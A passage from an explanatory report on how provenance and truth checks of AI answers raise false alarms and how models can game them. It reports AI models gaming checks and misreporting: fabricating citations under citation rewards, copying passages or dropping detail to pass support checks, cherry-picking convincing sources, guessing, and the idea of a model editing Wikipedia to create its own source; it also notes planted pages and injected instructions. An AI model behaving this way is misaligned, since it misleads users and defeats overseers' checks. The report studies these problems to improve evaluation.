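| Inference | A visitor who arrives at half past nine will have to wait. | The page gives only the opening time. |
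| Synthesis | This is the only museum in town that opens on Mondays. | The evidence is spread over the pages of every museum in town. |
| Common knowledge | Museums have objects on display. | Hardly anyone bothers to write it down. |
| New finding | Tuesday is the quietest day, according to the chatbot's own analysis of ticket sales. | Nobody has published the result. |

A person applying Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test should pass the first two claims, and could pass the third if the chatbot cited all the pages.

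Automatic checks are often stricter. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instructed their judge model to use no world knowledge and to mark a sentence as unsupported unless it found a clear excerpt that fully supported it. A judge following these instructions is likely to mark a synthesis as unsupported, because no single excerpt contains it.

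Huang and colleagues point out that syntheses also tend to lack citations. A check that examines only cited claims skips them, and one that requires a source for every claim flags them whether or not they are true.

### False alarms in company accounts

A test on financial questions gives an idea of how common these false alarms can be. FinanceBench is a 2023 benchmark of questions about companies' financial filings. Its public release includes 2,400 answers from 16 language-model set-ups, and people labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (July 2026) used these labels to test a provenance check on the 1,617 answers that gave a figure, 31.2% of which were wrong.

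The check is a simple program that flags an answer if its figure doesn't appear on the page containing the evidence. It flagged 39.5% of the answers. Its precision, which here means the share of flagged answers that were wrong, was 0.455. Its recall, the share of wrong answers that it flagged, was 0.574. The counts follow from these rates:

- 39.5% of 1,617 is about 638 flags.
- 45.5% of 638 is about 290 errors caught, which leaves 348 false alarms.
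- 31.2% of 1,617 is about 505 wrong answers, so the check missed 215.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 290 | 215 | 505 |
| Correct answers | 348 | 764 | 1,112 |
| Total | 638 | 979 | 1,617 |

Of the 979 unflagged answers, 764 (78.0%) were correct, compared with 68.8% of all answers. But a user who saw only the unflagged answers would miss 348 correct ones, nearly a third of all the correct answers.

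Many of the false alarms are correct answers that have to be calculated. FinanceBench has 51 questions whose correct answer is a number that a program can compare. For 32 of them, that number isn't in the cited evidence because it is a derived quantity, such as an average over several years.

Tesseract Academy tried two changes that might have reduced the false alarms, and both ruined the check. The first was to search for the figure in the whole filing instead of on one page. A filing contains a median of 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the evidence page, so a wrong figure will usually match something by coincidence. This version flagged about 66 answers, of which 18 were wrong. Picking 66 answers at random would have found about 21 wrong ones.

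The second change was to excuse any figure that arithmetic could reconstruct from the numbers in the evidence, which excused 629 of the 638 flagged answers. A page with 69 numbers has 2,346 pairs of numbers, and adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing each pair gives more than ten thousand results, so almost any figure will be close to one of them. The study also reports that the excused answers were wrong more often (45.8%) than the others (22.2%), but there were only nine others, two of them wrong, so this comparison means little.

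A narrower arithmetic test worked better. When an answer included a calculation that didn't add up, the answer was wrong 91% of the time. But only 1.4% of answers included such a calculation, so the test found 4% of the errors.

The main check used an evidence page supplied by the benchmark, not the model, which is an advantage an overseer would not normally have. Some of the models had answered without seeing any documents. In ordinary use, a model might take a figure from the wrong page and cite that page, and the check would accept the figure because it appears there.

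### When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms

The same check was much more precise on some models than on others. 93% of its flags were correct in a set-up that got 78% of its answers wrong, but only 21% were correct in one that got 11% wrong.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If *e* is the share of claims that are false, the share of flags that are correct is:

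0.9*e* / (0.9*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*))

For 1,000 claims, this gives:

| False claims | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The checker is equally good in all three rows. It raises more false alarms in the last row because there are more true claims to flag by mistake, and it catches fewer errors because there are fewer to catch. When only 1% of claims are false, the checker could flag no more than about 0.9% of the true claims if half of its flags are to be correct.

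The FinanceBench results fit this explanation. Across all the models, the check flagged 57.4% of wrong answers and 31.3% of correct ones. At those rates, 87% of flags would be correct if 78% of answers were wrong, and 18% would be correct if 11% were wrong. Tesseract Academy found similar figures of 93% and 21%. If a newer model made fewer mistakes, an even larger share of the same check's flags would therefore be false alarms.

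### What do truth checks wrongly flag?

A truth check can clear many of the claims that a provenance check wrongly flags, because it can do the arithmetic or consult other sources. But it also raises false alarms, often because, as with SAFE, its search finds no useful evidence. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two researchers independently judged 300 claims without seeing the verdicts of VeriScore, SAFE's successor. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so about a third of its flags were false alarms.

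The choice of sources affects this rate. When the researchers checked each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, only two-fifths of the web-supported claims still passed.

A checker that relies on memory can wrongly flag true reports of recent events. In January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that when Brian Barrett, an editor at Wired, asked chatbots about it, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media had caused the confusion. Perplexity also got it wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) notes that chatbots can in theory answer questions about the news, but their makers may not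 have optimised them for it.

In *RealFactBench* (2025), a test on real-world claims, the older model GPT-4o was 70% accurate on claims from before 2024 and 49% accurate on later ones. Both misses and false alarms lower accuracy, and the later claims may have been harder for other reasons, so we can't attribute the whole drop to false alarms on new events.

A checker can wrongly flag an old statement if it compares the statement with current facts. For example, a report from January 2025 may correctly name Alice as the head of a company that Bob runs today. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) deals with this by attaching a reference time to each claim and labelling the claim by whether it was true then.

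Minority views that prove right are harder to protect. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, while most doctors blamed stress and acid. A truth check that correctly weighed the medical literature of the time would have flagged their claim. Searching more widely would not have helped here or in the Haymarket case.

Huang and colleagues allow for such reversals by keeping their benchmark's labels open to revision after release. But someone still has to find the evidence and persuade the reviewers, so a correct minority view can stay mislabelled for a long time.

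### Ambiguous claims and wrong labels

Some apparent false alarms come from the answer key. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets used to test what they call fact verifiers. These are models that decide whether a document supports a statement. (This team is not the one that studied unsuitable sources.)

Four language models judged every example. The researchers then read the 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the original label and gave reasons that three judge models accepted. They found that 117 examples (6.7% of the total) were mislabeled and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous.

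In one ambiguous example, a football report calls a team "United" and the statement calls it the "Red Devils". Readers who know that this is Manchester United's nickname will accept the statement, but others may reject it. In other examples the doubt was about rounding, such as whether "1000" is a fair report of 1000.3. The most common problem, found in 38% of the ambiguous examples, was that the document gave incomplete or indirect information.

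The original annotators' wrong labels were mostly false alarms. After the clean-up, the collection had about a fifth fewer unsupported examples and slightly more supported ones, even though the ambiguous examples had been removed. Most of the 117 corrections must therefore have changed "unsupported" to "supported".

The researchers warn that the combined figure of about 16% doesn't apply to the original datasets. They had already used a language model to remove many unclear statements, and they didn't read the examples on which all four models agreed with the label. Even so, the clean-up moved MiniCheck, the small support checker mentioned earlier, from second place to fifth among the nine models ranked.

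Answer keys can also contain clerical errors. FinanceBench stores its correct answers in two files, and Tesseract Academy found that 15 of the 51 comparable answers differ by a factor of exactly 100. For example, one file has "1.9%" and the other has 0.019. An automatic truth check that used the second file without converting the units would mark "1.9%" as wrong.

### What do false alarms cost?

Wrong flags take up reviewers' time, which is easier to estimate than their other effects. Cleaning up the 14 datasets took researchers about four minutes per example. At that pace, the 638 FinanceBench flags would take 43 hours to review, 23 of them spent on correct answers. In the invented example with 1% false claims, a reviewer would spend 48 minutes for each error found. Research reports could take far longer to review, since Huang and colleagues report that a single claim can take hours to check.

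An overseer can save this time by withholding every flagged answer, but then users lose the flagged answers that were correct. Over the whole FinanceBench test, the check would withhold 1.2 correct answers for each wrong one. That could be worthwhile for an investor about to act on a wrong figure. For the set-up with an 11% error rate, it would withhold nearly four correct answers for each wrong one, which is a worse trade-off.

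Reviewers may also stop taking flags seriously. Hospital staff respond more slowly to monitors that keep sounding for no good reason, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In the invented example with 1% false claims, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92% of the time but catch none of the errors. The FinanceBench study doesn't show how often reviewers ignore flags on AI answers, because nobody had to act on its flags.

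### When a model learns from the flags

A reviewer can overrule a false alarm, but when the check supplies a training reward, the model may learn to stop writing the kinds of sentences that get flagged.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. Let *a* be the support rate for sentences the model writes itself, *c* the rate for sentences it copies from the passages, and *ρ* the share of sentences it copies. The reward is then:

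*R* = *a* + *ρ*(*c* − *a*)

A copied sentence almost always passes, so *c* is larger than *a* and every extra copied sentence raises the reward. False alarms widen this gap, because a checker is more likely to reject a sound inference than a sentence copied word for word from the passage. If 90% of a model's own sentences and 98% of its copied ones are supported, the gap with a perfect checker is 8 points. If the checker wrongly rejects one in ten of the model's own supported sentences, *a* falls to 81% and the gap grows to 17 points.

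Pham and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B with this reward:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that passed the support check | 87.1% | 98.9% |
| Words copied from the passages | 38.8% | 72.8% |
| Average length of an answer | 74 words | 14 words |
| Score for containing the expected short answers | 45.5 | 27.6 |

The model had learned to avoid paraphrasing, and its answers became less useful. False alarms were only part of the cause. On a related dataset, human annotators found that 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones, so even a perfect checker would have rewarded copying to some extent.

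Penalising the copying made the model decline to answer 64.5% of the questions. It worked better to give no credit for sentences that were copied or merely restated the question, and to credit the rest only if they were supported. Across four models and five datasets, this reward reduced the error rate among the remaining sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by a median of 46%.

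Training for truth can also remove detail. Wang and colleagues gave their models the main reward only if the judge accepted every claim in an answer, with a small penalty for thin answers. One false alarm therefore forfeits the main reward. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of each other, an entirely true answer with 14 claims passes only 49% of the time, while one with six claims passes 74% of the time.

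Their published averages show how many correct and wrong claims the models made per answer:

| Model and test | Correct claims, before → after | Wrong claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, questions about a supplied document | 12.1 → 5.9 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about a supplied document | 7.1 → 4.2 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |
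| MiMo-7B, general long answers | 19.7 → 14.4 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, general long answers | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On biographies, where most claims had been wrong, Qwen3-4B lost about two correct claims per answer and more than nine wrong ones. On general long answers, where most claims had been right, it lost more than nine correct claims and about two wrong ones. Part of the loss on biographies came from the trained model declining about 30% of those questions. Some of the lost claims may have been padding that readers wouldn't miss. Rewarding the model for making more claims made its answers longer but less accurate.

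Whether training can avoid this loss is still unclear. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) added rewards for the number of supported claims and for the overall quality of the answer. The share of correct claims rose by an average of 23 percentage points, and the answers contained 23% more correct claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* independently tried to reproduce this and found a much smaller gain in accuracy, while supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9. But it used only about a tenth of the original training steps, so it doesn't refute the first result.

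## How can a provenance check be gamed?

A model games a provenance check when its citations score well without giving readers better evidence. It can do this without intending to deceive. If the check misses a fault and its score is used in training, answers with that fault can earn as much reward as good ones. People outside the system can also game the check by publishing a page for the model to find. If the model reports the page accurately, the citation will pass.

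### Inventing references that nobody looks up

The weakest provenance check tests only whether an answer has references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked whether models invent references because such checks reward them. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for, which here would mean giving answers that look sourced but aren't.

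Naboulsi registered the predictions and methods before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. Each field had 100 questions about well-known works, 100 about real but rarely cited works, and 100 with no correct citation, so any reference a model gave for those last 100 was either mistaken or invented.

Twelve open-weight checkpoints (saved versions of models that anyone can download) from three model families answered every question. Each family supplied a base version, trained only to predict text, and three versions from successive stages of post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Naboulsi used four prompts: one with no added instruction, one with a request for at least two citations, one with a request for a longer answer, with no mention of citations, and one with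 a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.

This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Databases and a judge model with web search then checked whether the cited works existed. The table shows the estimated share of fabricated answers, meaning those with at least one invented citation. The last two rows include three checkpoints that Naboulsi added later.

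| Checkpoints | No instruction | Asked for citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base versions, original twelve | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained versions, original twelve | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base versions, all fifteen | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained versions, all fifteen | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

Asking for citations therefore changed the post-trained versions' rate by 47.8 points more than the base versions' rate, or 41.5 points more with all fifteen checkpoints. The rise among post-trained versions is more dependable than the result for base versions. Base versions rarely cited anything, so they had little opportunity to fabricate, and one base model added later, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48% to 72% when asked for citations.

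Asking for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for invented references. The prompt for a longer answer tested this. The fabrication rate of post-trained versions was 28.4 points higher when they were asked for citations than when they were asked for a longer answer. The difference was 12.6 points under the original scoring, which accepted some false matches from the databases.

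Fabrication also rose with post-training, from 4.8% in the base versions to 56.7% in the final ones on the questions about rarely cited works. Most of the increase came from the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The later stages, which use rewards, added less. This is some evidence against the idea that rewards caused the fabrication, although the example answers may have taught the same habit.

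Post-training raised fabrication at about the same rate for rarely cited works as for well-known ones, with an odds ratio of 1.09 per stage (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), where 1 means no difference. Naboulsi had predicted the steepest rise for rarely cited works, because a model is unlikely to have memorised those references and so would be especially likely to invent one. With twelve checkpoints, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, it had an 83% chance, and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

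In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a careless evaluator would reward this behaviour. The evaluator was trained on the number of citations, their format, and the plausibility of their author names and venues, with no information about whether the works existed. Given pairs of answers from a model family not seen in training, it preferred the post-trained answer over the base one 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. The evaluator was mainly rewarding the number of citations, and convincing detail made almost no difference.

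Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward hacking explains fabricated sources is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may instead be more obedient, and a model that obeys a request for sources without being able to look them up will invent some. Testing which explanation is right would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changed.

The rates are uncertain too. On a hand-checked sample, the checking system missed about 22% of the invented citations, and about 22% of the citations it flagged as invented were real. Naboulsi was the only person who labelled that sample. None of the models was a closed commercial model, and none could search, so the rates don't apply to current research agents. In the comparison by Onweller and colleagues, those agents' links nearly always worked.

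Looking up every reference defeats this tactic, and a system can require the lookup. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a small model to find the paper that a passage should cite. The model's final answer must be a paper that it has already retrieved and that appears in the academic index Semantic Scholar, so it can't make one up, though it can still choose the wrong one. Allowing a model to be unsure may also help. In Naboulsi's study, 68% of answers contained a citation when the prompt included no instruction, and 32% did when it included an instruction to prefer uncertainty to a wrong citation.

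### Citing everything

If references have to be real, a model can attach many real ones to each claim to increase the chance that one of them supports it. This raises citation recall.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a model to write critiques. The model was rewarded for recall, based on how many of the points in human critiques it also made. This led it to write too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark performance fell. The researchers switched to an F1 score, which also penalises unneeded points, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques. They then had to tell the judge to look for repetition.

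The equivalent remedy for citations is to measure precision as well, for example with ALCE's test of removing one source at a time. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search and research tools, found that only 33.1% of the sources listed by Gemini's deep research agent were necessary, and that its answers never cited 14.5% of the listed sources. Gemini listed more sources than it needed, but these figures don't show that training on a reward caused this.

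Human raters can reward an AI for citing sources that don't support its claims. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous AI answers to their own questions. Answers with more cited sources tended to win. On about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to classify each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. In their statistical model of the votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. With either coefficient, an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale would win about 57% of otherwise even contests. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

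Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A better answer may also happen to have more citations, of both kinds.

Other raters seem to prefer fewer citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers with access to the cited sources chose between answers to scientific questions. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. A second, much smaller set of comparisons showed the same pattern.

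The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues estimate the effect of extra citations with variety held fixed, so their result may partly reflect raters' dislike of seeing the same few papers cited repeatedly. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, which is closer to measuring variety. Both results could be explained by raters liking to see many different sources. But only the *Search Arena* analysis tested whether the sources supported the claims, and its results suggest that ordinary users' votes are a poor substitute for that test.

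The four language models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges all favoured varied sources more strongly than people did, but they didn't share a preference about the number of citations. One of them, Skywork, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations, while two others showed no significant preference.

### Making claims too weak to fail

A model can also pass the support check by writing claims that almost any source would support. "The museum welcomes visitors" is safer than "The museum opens at ten", but much less useful. Some scoring rules reward sentences that need no source just as much. In the earlier museum example, "Here is how to plan your visit" received a full score under DR Tulu's citation reward. Adding four more sentences like it would raise the citation reward from 0.70 to 0.80, as much as deleting the false sentence about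 closing time would.

The remedy for non-answers is to score usefulness separately. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system that searched the web and answered questions with quoted references. The researchers tested it on TruthfulQA, where "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. GPT-3, the model WebGPT was built on, gave that reply to 49% of the questions under one prompt. WebGPT almost always tried to answer. Its answers were true 75% of the time, but both true and informative only 54% of the time.

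TruthfulQA scores whether an answer is informative separately from whether it is true, and the same separation works for provenance. Zhu and colleagues' version of the citation reward gives less credit when cited claims are trivial fragments, and Pham and colleagues gave no credit for sentences that only restated the question.

### Choosing only the favourable sources

A report can pass all these tests and still mislead if the model leaves out the evidence against its conclusion. In the 2021 WebGPT study by Nakano and colleagues, raters compared pairs of answers and judged accuracy from the references supplied, without doing their own research. Like GopherCite, the best version of WebGPT kept whichever of 64 answers scored highest with a reward model trained on such choices. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers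 to find convincing", even when those references don't reflect the evidence fairly.

A model can game a provenance check by citing only the sources that people are likely to find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly represent the evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". The researchers expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions.

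*DeepTRACE* found that later agents gave one-sided answers in 54.7% to 94.8% of cases, depending on the agent. GPT-5's deep research agent gave one-sided answers to questions that framed the same debate from opposite sides. The agents may never have looked for contrary evidence, so these results don't prove that they found it and left it out.

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how a search can become one-sided without deliberate selection. An agent that first opens a supporting document may search for similar ones and stop before it finds a counterargument. They propose a way to estimate how far this has distorted the evidence. The overseer fixes a pool of *N* documents and gives each a score *Y* from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). The target is the average score over the whole pool. The agent reads only some of the documents, so the average score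 of those may be far from the target.

Their method, CESS, starts with a prediction *m* of every document's score, made before the search. It then corrects the average prediction, *m̄*, using the documents that the agent did read:

estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × the sum of (*Y* − *m*) / (*N* × *p* × *s*)

*K* is the maximum number of search rounds, *p* is the probability that the agent would pick that document, and *s* is the probability that it would still be searching by then. Dividing by *p* and *s* gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to read.

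In an invented pool, two documents support a claim (score 1) and two oppose it (score −1), so the true average is 0. The agent reads one document, picking each supporting one with probability 0.4 and each opposing one with probability 0.1, so the document it reads scores 0.6 on average. If every prediction is 0, CESS gives 1 / (4 × 0.4) = 0.625 after a supporting document and −1 / (4 × 0.1) = −2.5 after an opposing one. The agent reads a supporting document 80% of the time, so the estimates average 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which is correct. But neither estimate is close to 0, and −2.5 isn't a possible score. The practical version of CESS therefore applies only about half of the correction.

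Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews. It reduced the mean error from 0.174 to 0.158 compared with averaging the documents read. It also reduced the gap between estimates made with supporting documents first and those made with opposing documents first, from 0.245 to 0.148. Without the reduced correction, CESS was less accurate than averaging. The improvements were larger for a public research agent, where the error fell by 60% and the gap by 87%.

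To use CESS, an overseer needs a fixed pool of documents and a record of the agent's selection probabilities, which few users of a commercial agent will have. Even then, CESS corrects only the overseer's estimate, and the report stays one-sided.

A more direct remedy is to require a search for contrary evidence. Nakano and colleagues suggest debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim, but they didn't test it. *VeriTrace* (2026), a research agent, scores the quality of its sources and records where they disagree, but it can't fully prevent early search results from biasing a report.

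### Pages planted by outsiders

A model could also create the source it cites. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. WebGPT couldn't do this because it could only send search queries and follow existing links. An agent that can post online doesn't have that protection.

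In the documented cases, other people or their tools wrote the pages. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a false article ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, based on a championship that doesn't exist. According to his account in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026), Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later, but Claude did not. The OECD's collection of AI incidents also includes the case, as *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). A support check would have passed a citation to the article.

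ProPublica found a more elaborate example while investigating a Texas businessman. The website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals described a global oil-storage company with more than 850 employees. The company is legally registered, but everything on the site appears to be fictional. The reporters found no trace of its executives, and the phone numbers they called were dead. Google's AI Overview nevertheless described the business as real and as a recent winner of an industry award.

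The site also seems to be a case of one AI system using another's text as a source. Its code contained a leftover message inviting the user to request a feature in the "next prompt", and its registration led to a company that sells an AI website builder. ProPublica could not establish who made the site or whether they meant to deceive anyone. The hosting company suspended the site after the reporters asked about it.

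A Google spokesperson told ProPublica that there may be little high-quality information to match uncommon searches like these. The hot-dog championship was similar, since nobody had any reason to write that it didn't exist. But publishing a correction doesn't always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims.

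False sources can also become circular, like the works that Zhao and colleagues found in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google has responded by explicitly including attempts to manipulate AI answers in its spam policy, and that Google describes the change as a clarification of existing policy. Gizmodo reports that Google looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, and can lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results. PPC Land is sceptical because Google has previously introduced spam rules before it had systems that could enforce them at scale.

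### Filtering sources by comparing them

An AI system can also try to remove unreliable pages before it writes. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a method called Truthful Text Summarization, which compares sources with each other and needs no list of correct answers:

1. The system divides the retrieved sources into two groups at random.
2. It summarises each group and splits the summary into single claims.
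3. It judges each source on the claims from the other group, so a page can't influence the claims used to judge it. A language model records whether the sources support, contradict or don't address each claim.
4. It scores each source by its agreement with the others, removes those with low scores and writes the answer from the rest.

Simple agreement would be easy to fake, so the score for a pair of sources is:

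agreement on the same claim − agreement across different claims

Suppose two pages contradict every claim. Their verdicts always match on the same claim, but they also always match across different claims, so the pages score 1 − 1 = 0. If half the claims are true, two accurate pages always agree on the same claim but match only about half the time across different claims, so they score about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The experiments kept sources that scored at least 0.06 on average.

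Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers subjects such as news and drugs. Each question came with seven artificial sources: four reliable, one correct but very short, one deceptive, and one containing instructions meant to take over the AI system's answer. The table shows the share of correct answers.

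| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise all the sources | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Ask the model to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Remove claims without majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

Another test added four sources that contradicted every claim. Scoring by majority agreement rewarded these sources and ranked the page with the hidden instructions above the truthful sources. The new method scored the four sources near zero and kept the truthful ones on top. It cost about $0.07 per question.

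The conditions were favourable because the reliable sources outnumbered the bad ones and, as paraphrases of one correct answer, were bound to agree. Some of the gain also came from removing a page that gave the model instructions, which a more resistant model might have ignored.

The method assumes that sources make their mistakes independently. Pages copied from one false article would agree on its particular mix of claims, and this would be scored as informed agreement. The method also needs several sources on the same subject, and Germain's article was the only one on the hot-dog championship. An overseer could reject any claim that rests on a single unfamiliar page, but this would also reject true claims about obscure subjects.

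## How can a truth check be gamed?

A fabricated page like the one about the hot-dog championship can also fool a truth check that searches the web. A model can raise its score on its own, without becoming more accurate, by guessing when it lacks the answer, avoiding specific statements, making its mistakes more convincing, or giving the answer the grader is likely to accept.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

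Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a random day of the year, with a 1/365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Letting the model search the web doesn't change this, because guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining when the search fails.

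To make abstention pay, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. (For a threshold of 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.)

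In 2025, nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide a fair answer with invented details may still score higher than "I don't know".

They argue from incentives rather than from an experiment, but training results are consistent with their argument. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But under this reward, a model could get full marks by never answering. A smaller reward for abstaining avoids that problem. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning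 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It defines the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers / all questions that the model did not answer correctly

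The denominator includes abstentions. On one version of the firm's leaderboard, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%, while Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%. So when Gemini 3 Pro failed to give the right answer, it was about five times as likely as Grok 4.20 to have given a wrong one instead of abstaining.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions, and it can rank models very differently from accuracy. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of its answers were wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its rate was 26%, so only about 22% were wrong. GPT-5 is far more accurate, but if the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Haiku scores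 higher, with about −6 to GPT-5's −10.

At least one prominent ranking now gives some credit for not guessing. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index takes 10% of its total from accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% from the non-hallucination rate. Even that small weight can make guessing lower a model's score. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on the other 25. If the index uses the raw percentages, the model earns 10 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.50 = 7.5 points. If it then guesses on ten of the 25 and gets five right, its accuracy rises to 55%, but its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 67% and its total falls to 7.2.

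A model with little factual knowledge can also get a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. On a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

### Saying little, or nothing specific

The same problem affects long answers. If the score is the share of claims that are true, one true claim scores as well as fifty, and one is much easier to get right. A model can also fill an answer with true claims about something else. Chen and colleagues saw this in an early experiment when they were training a model to write more factual long answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and listed many correct facts about immigration law.

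To prevent this, they built a reward from three parts:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number that a web search supports. The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. *W* is meant to keep answers relevant. It is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. *λ* and *μ* weight the last two parts. The table shows the results of training Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the original model's.

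| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
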